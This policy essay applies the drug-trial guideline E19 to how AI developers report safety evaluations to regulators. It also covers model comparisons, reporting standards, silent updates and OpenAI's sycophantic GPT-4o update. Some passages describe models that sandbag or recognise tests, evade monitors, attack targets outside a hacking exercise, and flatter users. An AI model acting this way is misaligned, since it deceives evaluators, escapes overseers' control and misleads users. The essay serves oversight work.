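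The researchers assumed that doctors would continue to report, for all patients, every serious event and every event that led to a change of dose or the end of treatment, and that only other events would be sampled. Cancer doctors grade side effects by severity. Grades 1 and 2 are mild to moderate, grade 3 is severe, and grade 4 requires urgent life-saving treatment. The researchers looked for side effects of grade 3 or above that were at least 2 percentage points more common with the drug than without it, and for milder ones that were at least 5 percentage points more common.

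Schilsky's *Data collection and optimization in cancer clinical trials seeking sNDA/sBLA* reports counts from 17,184 patients. Doctors already knew of 34 of the 43 severe side effects that met the threshold, and 20 of the 24 milder ones. The other 13 were new findings that a sample could have missed. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples from each trial at each of five target sizes, from 200 to 600 patients, and counted how often the difference still showed up. The table shows three of the severe side effects.

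| Side effect | Extra cases with the drug, in percentage points | Found with 200 patients | Found with 400 | Found with 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 2.1 | 51% | 52% | 65% |
| Abdominal pain | 3.4 | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Low white blood cell count | 6.7 | 77% | 90% | 98% |

Samples of 600 patients missed the weight-loss effect about one time in three, even though they contained 91% of the trial's 656 patients. Schilsky (2012), an earlier presentation in *Panel 1*, explains why. If a drug's true excess is exactly 2 points and the threshold is also 2 points, the estimate from a sample will fall below the threshold half the time, however large the sample is. A larger sample helps only when the true excess is well away from the threshold.

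Adding patients also narrows the margin of error slowly. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of a side effect from 3% to 6%. With 200 patients on the drug and 200 on the comparison treatment, the margin of error on that 3-point difference is about 4 points either way. With 1,000 in each group, it is still nearly 2 points.

Small samples also produce false signals, which are differences that do not appear in the full trial. In one trial of 813 patients with bowel cancer, samples of 200 patients averaged 8.8 false signals. The average fell to 3.6 with 400 patients and 2.0 with 600.

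Kaiser and colleagues concluded that samples of at least 400 patients frequently detected the new side effects. Abrams, Erwin and colleagues (2009), in *Data Submission Standards and Evidence Requirements*, recommended sampling 400 to 500 patients in trials for cancer that had spread, and 400 to 900 in trials of treatment given after surgery, which can enrol thousands. They advised against sampling in trials with fewer than 600 patients, where it would save little. Of the sampling methods they compared, they preferred picking whole hospitals at random, including small, medium and large ones, because picking individual patients would require staff at every hospital to follow two sets of rules.

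Collecting data selectively could have saved a lot of work. In the trial that showed weight loss, mild and moderate events made up about three-quarters of everything doctors recorded. Across the trials, the researchers also reviewed 136,608 records of patients' other medicines, and none contributed to a change in a drug's label. When the project polled trial sites, more than 85% of 110 respondents said collecting less data would have a moderate or significant effect on their resources.

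Four of the five organisations that supplied trials were drug companies, which stood to save money from sampling, although the FDA reviewed the analysis plan. More importantly, the researchers tested sampling only alongside full reporting of serious events. Their results support sampling to detect sizeable differences in common side effects, but not to detect rare and dangerous ones, which a sample of 400 would usually miss.

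The FDA accepted only part of the proposal. In 2009 it said the findings could apply to all classes of drugs and promised new guidance. The researchers had wanted to sample grade 3 and 4 events that were neither serious nor a reason to change treatment, but in its 2016 guidance the FDA told sponsors of cancer trials to collect every grade 3 and 4 event, and grade 2 events affecting vital organs such as the heart or liver. Schilsky had objected to the same rule in a 2012 draft, pointing out that the FDA's 2001 guidance was more lenient. The FDA's caution seems right, given how often samples of 400 missed severe side effects in the simulation.

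### What critics of E19 changed

ICH published a draft of E19 for comment in 2019. EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH guideline E19* (2019) records replies from 18 organisations and individuals, several of them hostile. According to Thanh Hai, the drafting group met in Singapore that November to review the public comments. The draft is available as FDA's *E19 Optimisation of Safety Data Collection* (2019). Comparing it with the final guideline shows what changed, but not which comments led to the changes.

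Several critics doubted that anyone ever knows a drug's safety well enough to justify collecting safety data selectively. A research database group at the Spanish medicines agency wrote that no one does before approval, and very seldom soon after it. Germany's medical ethics committees pointed to common anti-inflammatory painkillers, whose heart risks became known after 10 to 25 years on the market. Even a German industry association thought that assuming such knowledge looked like "a form of scientific hubris". The group that coordinates clinical trial regulators across the EU opposed any selective collection before a drug's first approval.

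The final text partly meets the critics' objections. The draft would have let sponsors collect less data before approval if other ongoing trials would supply what was missing. The final version limits reduced collection before approval to "rare cases" in which completed trials already provide enough data. It also excludes gene therapies and rare diseases and expands the draft's list of nine factors to 14.

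The German committees also proposed a minimum of 1,000 patients with complete safety records, which would give about a 95% chance of seeing a serious event at least once if it affects roughly 3 people in 1,000. The European drug industry federation, EFPIA, asked for a threshold as well, so that companies would know when to apply. E19 still doesn't set one, and a footnote says only that the number of patients should "sufficiently exceed" the figures in an older ICH guideline. Regulators therefore keep their discretion, and a sponsor can't be sure it has enough patients until it asks.

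Another dispute concerned "non-serious" events. The ethics committees listed hair loss, impaired vision and fatigue, which can make patients miserable without meeting the definition of serious. The EU trial regulators added that events such as recurrent diarrhoea may cause patients to stop taking their medicine. The Spanish group argued from experience that mild reactions help investigators understand severe ones of the same type. Non-serious events nevertheless stayed on the list of data that sponsors may reduce. A sponsor would have to record hair loss only if it made a patient stop taking the drug or if the trial plan listed it as an event of special interest.

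The critics had more success in changing the rules on patients' other medicines. The draft would have let trials stop recording these medicines, but the Spanish group and the EU regulators replied that they needed the records to tell whether the trial drug or another one had caused a reaction. The final text requires sponsors to record these medicines at the start of the trial but lets them skip later changes. This compromise is reasonable given the finding that such records had never altered a label, but it will miss interactions with medicines that patients start taking during the trial.

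The EU regulators also criticized the draft's claim that collecting less data would relieve patients, calling it a "pseudo-argument". They said patients would hardly notice the difference, and doctors might end up with more work because they would have to decide whether each event belonged on the form. The final version drops the claim. It also replaces "Optimisation" in the title with "A Selective Approach", after complaints that a guideline about collecting less data should not describe that as an improvement. Studies that only observe patients in ordinary care are no longer covered.

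The final text is looser than the draft in two places. Under the draft, sponsors were to collect significant events that led doctors to reduce the dose. The final list includes events that led a patient to stop the drug, but not those that led to a lower dose. The draft also required trials that begin with full collection to have a plan for an independent data monitoring committee to approve the switch to reduced collection. The final text omits this requirement, although EFPIA had asked for such approval in more cases.

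## Sorting a model's evaluations at release

An AI regulator can borrow E19's basic division, in which developers always report on serious harms and the regulator samples only from the rest. Developers can easily send every score, but it is harder to decide whether each score should come with the full method, the transcripts of notable runs, or a random selection of the other transcripts.

The word "relevant" in the EU Code leaves much of that decision to the developer. The six criteria below would give the regulator a firmer basis for making it.

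### Six criteria

The severity of the possible harm is the best starting point, because the regulator can assess it before anyone runs a test. The Code's four compulsory risks can serve as the list of subjects, and an embarrassing result would not let a developer remove a test from it. But sorting by subject is crude. It would include an easy chemistry quiz and leave unclear whether Astra's coding simulation counts. The regulator should name such borderline tests itself, as drug regulators can add events of special interest to a trial plan.

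A result near or above a warning line needs more supporting evidence than one far below it, because a small change in scoring could reverse the conclusion. Astra's score on hands-on biology, for example, crossed the warning line when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Regulators should therefore measure closeness from the highest plausible score. They also need to know when the developer drew the line. The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those ranges before running the test. This criterion can't be applied to some tests of behaviour because they have no warning line.

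If the decision to release a model rested on a particular result, the regulator should be able to check that result thoroughly. STREAM helps by asking developers to say when a test is not central to their safety assessment. But developers often weigh their evidence as a whole and can truthfully say that no single test was decisive. A developer may also have ignored a test that should have stopped the release. Developers therefore have good reason to send the regulator more about a decisive test, but the fact that a test was not decisive is a poor reason to send less about it.

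Results that contradict a developer's claims are especially valuable to a regulator, and the developer has little reason to point them out. For example, Astra's attacks on outside targets in the hacking exercise would be hard to reconcile with a claim that a model stays within its authorised tasks. This criterion is easiest to apply when the developer writes down its claims, and what would disprove them, before testing.

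Developers should send fuller records for new tests and new kinds of model because nobody has much experience of interpreting the scores. But a test's age alone should not reduce what they send, because a regulator that relaxed its demands as a test became familiar might do so just as the test stopped being informative. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns evaluators about "saturated" tests, on which the best models all score so well that the results no longer separate them. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU.

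Finally, some records cannot be recreated. A developer can quickly rerun a multiple-choice test if it has kept the snapshot, the questions and the settings, but it cannot easily repeat a study in which novices worked with the model for weeks. An AI agent working in a simulated workspace may act differently each time. Even simple tests are often harder to repeat than they look. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.

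A workable rule would set the default reporting requirement by severity before testing starts. Four other criteria (closeness to a threshold, reliance, contradiction and novelty) could then only increase what the developer sends, so the developer could not use them to justify leaving a bad result out of the report. The difficulty of recreating the data would determine what the developer has to store.

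### Applying the criteria

The table shows one way to apply the criteria. For every row, the developer also sends the score, the model version and a short description of the method.

| Kind of evaluation | What weighs most | Also always reported | Kept for request | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Severe harm; scores near or above warning lines | Results with and without safeguards; human scores; treatment of refusals | Questions and answers, which may be hazardous | Transcripts, under secure conditions |
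| Cyber | Severe harm; results that depend on instructions and tools | Wording of the instructions; every attack outside the exercise | Test environment and code | Other runs |
| Loss of control | Severe harm; unproven tests; runs that are hard to repeat | Every run graded severe; signs that the model underperformed on purpose | Simulator, grading instructions and all transcripts | Unflagged runs, to check the monitor |
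| Manipulation | Severe harm if widespread; new methods | Design and results of any study with human participants | Anonymised data from participants | Conversations |
| Resistance to misuse | Release decisions that rest on safeguards | Success rate for a stated number of attempts; the most serious successful attacks | Instructions for reproducing attacks | Failed attacks |
| Routine content tests | Mild harm; easy to rerun | Nothing more, unless the score worsens sharply | Questions and full method | A small share of transcripts |

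The last row needs a narrow definition. A company may class a test of how a model answers someone in a mental health crisis as an ordinary content test, like a test for swearing or bad manners, even though a wrong answer could contribute to a death. Critics of E19 made a similar complaint about the label "non-serious". The regulator should decide which content tests are routine based on the worst plausible outcome, regardless of how the company classifies them.

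Evaluations of resistance to misuse are awkward to report because the most informative transcripts are successful attacks, which are also instructions for attacking the model. The developer can report immediately that an attack worked and what it obtained, then let the regulator's staff inspect the technique on the developer's systems.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

E19 relaxes data collection for a drug that many people have already taken. The next trial may change the dose or the type of patient, but the molecule stays the same. A new AI model is like a new molecule. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, for example, the developer may have changed the training data, the training method and the design all at once. Experience with the older model suggests where to look for problems, but it cannot show that the new one lacks them.

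AI harms also arise differently from drug side effects, which nobody intends and whose frequency a large enough trial can estimate. People who misuse AI search for an approach that works, then repeat it and perhaps share it, so a regulator can learn little from a low failure rate in ordinary use about what they could achieve. Gray Swan assumed 15 attempts in its 8.5% estimate for Astra, and a real attacker may make many more. Unlike drugs, models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories are to test in ways that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

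Drug regulators can also rely on measurements that doctors have used for decades, such as blood pressure, which has a known relationship to strokes. Nobody has established how a model's score on a virology quiz relates to the chance of an epidemic. The US standards agency, NIST, acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A companion announcement, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, adds that common ways of analysing results may rest on unstated assumptions or misjudge the uncertainty.

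The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to justify why a test measures what they want to know, and to check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. Its guidance mainly covers automated capability tests. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards or of how a model tends to behave, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for the special problems of testing AI agents, though these are among the areas where a regulator most needs help.

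A regulator therefore has no good grounds for declaring a new model's safety "sufficiently characterised" as a whole. At most, it can reasonably accept that the new model is no worse than a particular older model on one particular risk.

### The Code's "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code sets out a claim of this kind. The signatory compares its new model with a "safe reference model", one systemic risk at a time. An older model may serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

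1. It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The signatory can see enough of its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

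The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
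3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased.

Signatories must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, they have six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment they skipped.

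A signatory whose model qualifies does not have to bring in outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release, or give independent evaluators free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory can also skip the Model Report updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for a company's most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it does not have to publish a summary of the report either. Even under Appendix 2, the signatory must still file the first Model Report, which must explain why the model meets the conditions.

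Developers already make comparisons like this. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes "relative capability assessments", in which a company might check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one it has already evaluated.

The approach is much better suited to a smaller, cheaper version of a model the company has tested thoroughly than to a new flagship model. Astra would probably have failed the third condition for loss of control if OpenAI had compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Although the coding simulation flagged Astra less often, monitors had become worse at following its reasoning, which could foreseeably make misbehaviour harder to catch.

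Appendix 2 has several weaknesses. Any model that predates the chapter can be a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. A company can more easily meet the condition about known differences if it has not looked for them. The appendix also does not expressly rule out comparing each model with the one just before it, which could allow small gains to add up. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested in full.

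The most serious problem is that the signatory decides whether its own justification is good enough. Under E19, drug companies should get regulators' agreement before they collect less data. Under the Code, the AI Office reads the justification in the Model Report, which may arrive only after release. If the signatory's quick benchmarks were misleading, the Code will already have exempted it from using the outside evaluators who might have noticed. The AI Office should ask for the comparison early enough to reject it while there is still time for outside testing.

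### What a usable result contains

Sending a score helps only if the regulator can interpret it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard for public reports on chemical and biological tests, but most of it would serve equally well for confidential filings and for other risks. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance to a threat:** which danger the test concerns, which scores would be worrying, and a sample question with an answer
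- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, how the evaluators created the answer key, and how well the graders agree with one another
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities
- **Performance:** typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions
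- **Comparison:** how people performed and how the evaluators recruited them, or why a human comparison would not make sense
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, predictions for future models, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The standard draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It excludes vague questions that a company could satisfy with empty text. For example, it covers whether someone independently reviewed the answer key rather than how the company developed the test.

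STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it completely, so a high score is no evidence that the model is safe. A regulator could still use the criteria to decide whether a filing is complete and send it back if not.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three spring 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the tests in the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly, and eight of those were met in full. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

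The study gives examples of what missing details can hide. OpenAI gave o3 an early version of the virology test that it later used on Astra, but in an easier format that asked for a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model appeared no better. When the test's makers required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The Gemini report compared the model with its predecessors but not with people. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the humans took the harder version of the test. The Claude report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test measured simple recall or complex planning.

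None of the three reports included sample questions, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. A regulator should request these specifically, since developers seem unlikely to volunteer them.

The study covered only three reports, all from before STREAM existed, and the researchers who judged them had helped write the standard. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. Reporting has since improved in places. For example, OpenAI's card for Astra gives the virology test's human average, scoring rule and warning line.

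The wider survey by Reuel and colleagues suggests that developers' own reports are particularly incomplete. Where a developer and an outside party both reported the same result, the developers gave 0.0% of the basic settings and the outside parties gave 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, only one party reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The survey covers public reports on benchmarks of every kind, so confidential safety filings may be more complete.

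For regulators, STREAM's list also needs a record of how evaluators changed their prompts or grading rules after seeing early results. Evaluators often make such changes, for good reasons such as reducing refusals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that they record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A regulator can use this record to tell whether evaluators were honestly trying to find the model's full ability or were looking for a convenient score.

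### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test two versions of each model. One has no safeguards and refuses nothing. Developers may have to build it specially, and they often call it a "helpful-only" model. The other is the version that the public will use, with its training to refuse dangerous requests and any filters on its inputs and outputs. The two results together lead to different decisions:

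| | Public version reliably refuses | Public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Low risk, even if the company publishes the model's weights | Possibly safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Possibly safe behind a restricted interface, if the company can protect the weights | The company must strengthen the safeguards before any release |

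A regulator that saw only refusal rates could not tell a harmless model from a dangerous one behind a good filter. The difference matters because people get past safeguards through cleverly worded prompts, further training or theft of the weights. If a company publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the evaluation of the model without safeguards is the more important one.

Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported both results in early 2025. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic gave results for a "low-refusal" version without saying how often that version refused, and Google reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Meta publicly described its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence.

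The researchers illustrated their argument with four models. On about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. But of 39 dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with 10–15%, or four to six requests. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they relied on questions that the public versions seldom refused. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their later summary, calls their risk thresholds arbitrary. The exercise shows how to use a pair of results, but it is too small to rank the models.

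A regulator has reason to want results on both a model's dangerous abilities and its refusals. Some people object that one good argument for safety should be enough, either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that it always refuses to use it. Bowen and colleagues reply that governments and companies also need to prepare for safeguards failing and for more capable models. Either argument could also be mistaken, and having both results lets the regulator check one against the other.

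A model without safeguards is also an attractive target for thieves, and some companies would have to create one just for testing. The paper proposes restricting access to the model and protecting it well. That seems sufficient for companies that already keep such models for their own tests, though smaller developers may find it harder.

The Code now calls for the comparison, but the agencies in California and New York receive only summaries and may never learn which version a company tested. The method addresses misuse by people and reveals little about whether a model would deceive its developer or act against instructions on its own.

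### Hazardous detail, trade secrets and workload

Developers' strongest objection to fuller reporting is that the details could help someone cause harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, reflects member companies' early thinking about who should see what:

| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, main findings, human participants' expertise, limitations |
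| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques used to enhance the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, including government agencies "when appropriate" | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test questions |

An evaluation's tier can change with its result. If a test reveals a weakness that could significantly raise biological risk, the company may withhold even the model's name. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted greater openness when a company claims its model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check that claim.

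This is sensible for public reports, but it means the most worrying results will have the fewest readers. The regulator may be the only outsider who sees them, so it should routinely receive everything in the second tier and decide for itself when it needs something from the third. The Frontier Model Forum does not make clear who judges when sharing with government is "appropriate". It suggests that companies could share vulnerabilities more widely after fixing them, or after a set period such as 12 months.

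Under STREAM, a company does not lose credit for keeping hazardous details out of a public report, provided an independent body has seen them and attests to them. For example, a company can remove a virus's name from a sample question and still show how hard the test is.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold evidence from a regulator than from the public. The Code says that EU confidentiality rules cover what signatories send to the AI Office. Elicitation is the most disputed area, because techniques for getting the best from a model can be commercially valuable and may also help attackers. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted still wanted companies to publish these techniques. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent or the general approach. That would not be enough for a regulator, which cannot judge a low score without knowing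 how hard the company tried to raise it.

Models that a company uses only internally raise greater concerns about secrecy. Charnock and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing four kinds of information about these models (capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance) and look for ways to reduce the risks. They intend their framework for both private reports to regulators and public documents.

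The last objection is the workload. McCaslin and colleagues tried to ask only for what a rigorous evaluation already produces, and when they wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were often enough. The Code also lets companies reuse earlier assessments that still apply. The burden falls on few companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the Code's drafting said they had assumed its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

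Reuel and colleagues point out that filling in forms by hand duplicates work and that few such forms have been widely adopted by evaluators. Regulators could accept settings and scores exported directly from the testing software, which would also reduce copying errors. Transcripts are the main expense, because someone may have to remove personal data or customers' code from each one before it leaves the company. For most transcripts, letting the regulator's inspectors read the originals on the developer's premises would be cheaper.

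## How released models change and whether a reported result still applies

A developer's test results can go out of date within months. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and it became less willing to answer sensitive questions. GPT-3.5 got much better at the number task over the same three months, so a regulator can't assume that updates always change results in the same direction.

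### What can change under the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the system around it, or the product through which people reach it. It calls a change a *silent update* if it materially affects users' experience and the company does not disclose it publicly.

The most obvious change is to the model's weights. A developer may train the model further, or store its weights at lower numerical precision (*quantization*) to make it cheaper to run. The developer may also offer a different model under an existing name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its programming interface (API) for 19 months while the model offered under it went through ten documented releases.

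Developers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by editing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes an instruction telling the model to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, and it removed the instruction four days after release. A short instruction can affect safety much more, as it did in the hacking exercise with Astra, where the instructions ruled out internet access.

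A month earlier, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning that its coding product, Claude Code, does before answering. It reversed the change after five weeks. Because users can turn this setting back up, a regulator testing for dangerous abilities should want results at the highest setting users can choose, as well as at the default. Neither change affected Anthropic's API, so a regulator testing there would have found nothing wrong.

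Filters can differ between products too. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not have these filters, so a refusal rate measured on one service may be wrong for the other. New tools can also change what a model can do. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once someone gives it tools and a lasting memory.

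A product name sometimes covers several models. According to Fortune (2025), GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT as a group of models behind a *router*, software that decides which model handles each request. OpenAI later began testing a router that moves sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT will say which model is active if asked. The Decoder reported that users got no notice of the switch. The second model may well handle such messages better, but a test of the default model would not measure the answers that a distressed user receives.

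Released models sometimes change by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine adjustment to the servers' workload raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. No reporting rule would have helped in those first weeks, because Anthropic did not know anything had changed.

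### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could tell which model a company was serving and find the safety tests that applied to it. They scored nine developers that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, which run models from several developers for paying customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

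The scorecard has 29 questions on version names, change logs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four separate questions apply to hosts. One rater scored public documents and ordinary API responses, using archived web pages to see what companies had published up to a year earlier. The evidence file has more than 270 entries, each with a source, a date and a passage of text.

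The developers averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The individual answers are more useful to a regulator than the totals:

| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to fix the exact version used | 5 of 9 |
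| Changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the log | 2 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name now points to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that the safety tests used | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot now running in the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to link a served response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 of 9 |

(The paper's text says that four developers document changes in behaviour, but its scores give three.)

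OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers can choose a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An auditor who queries that snapshot cannot tell whether the published scores came from it.

Anthropic came closest to naming what it had tested. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. A regulator should not discourage this cautious way of estimating danger. The report only needs to say which version produced each figure.

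Six of the hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Retirement dates also differed. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku on its own API in April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until September, 143 days later. A regulator that tracked only the developer's service would have missed that people could still use the model.

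The scorecard's main weakness is that it relies on one person's judgement. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. The totals also depend on the weighting, which gives a company up to three points for long notice before it retires a model but only one for letting outsiders connect a response to a safety evaluation.

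A zero means only that the rater found no public evidence. Most developers probably know internally which snapshot they tested, and the AI Office may learn it from a Model Report. Meta's API was also hard to inspect because it had a waiting list for part of the study. The finding that no developer offers a complete link is more reliable than the rankings, because the researchers looked for counterexamples on every question where all the companies scored zero. They also propose triggers for new tests and disclosures.

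### Contracts that discourage outside testing

A model's terms of service may forbid outsiders from checking it themselves. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking. Cohere bans use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", even though it earned the second-most points for transparency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build or support competing products, which the researchers think a company could apply to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

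It is a strict reading to count the broader clauses as restrictions, because a university lab testing refusals does not obviously compete with anyone. But the risk of being cut off is enough to deter people who depend on continued access. Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by auditors, academics and people working on governance, perhaps on condition that they publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company. The European Commission can already demand access to a model, so this protection would matter most to independent researchers, whose findings could alert a regulator to problems it has not looked for.

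### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly *sycophantic* (too eager to please). It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of customer feedback, memory and fresher data. One new training signal rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

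Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experts talk to the model, checked its safety and tried it on a small share of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable results and released the model.

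OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit them. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again.

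A rule requiring OpenAI to send the regulator every test score would not have caught this, because the scores were good and the warning was in the testers' comments. Regulators therefore have reason to ask developers to report serious internal disagreement along with the results, as the STREAM standard does. Regulators would also have needed to know that an update was coming. OpenAI published system cards only for big launches, and it did not announce this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI also gave too little detail in its release notes about what had changed.

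OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but outsiders cannot check how strongly the testers objected.

### Snapshot identifiers and change logs

Regulators can start by requiring every reported result to carry a snapshot identifier. The identifier shows which version the developer says it tested and lets the regulator ask for that version again. It does not prove that customers receive the same version, because the model name in an API response is the company's own statement, and the system prompt or filters can change while the name stays the same. The report should also record the system prompt, filters, tools and reasoning setting used in the test.

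A *content hash* is a stronger identifier. It is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Replicate labels each version this way and keeps old versions available, which shows that commercial hosts can do it. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies. A regulator with access to a developer's servers could compute the hashes itself for both the model under test and the model in service.

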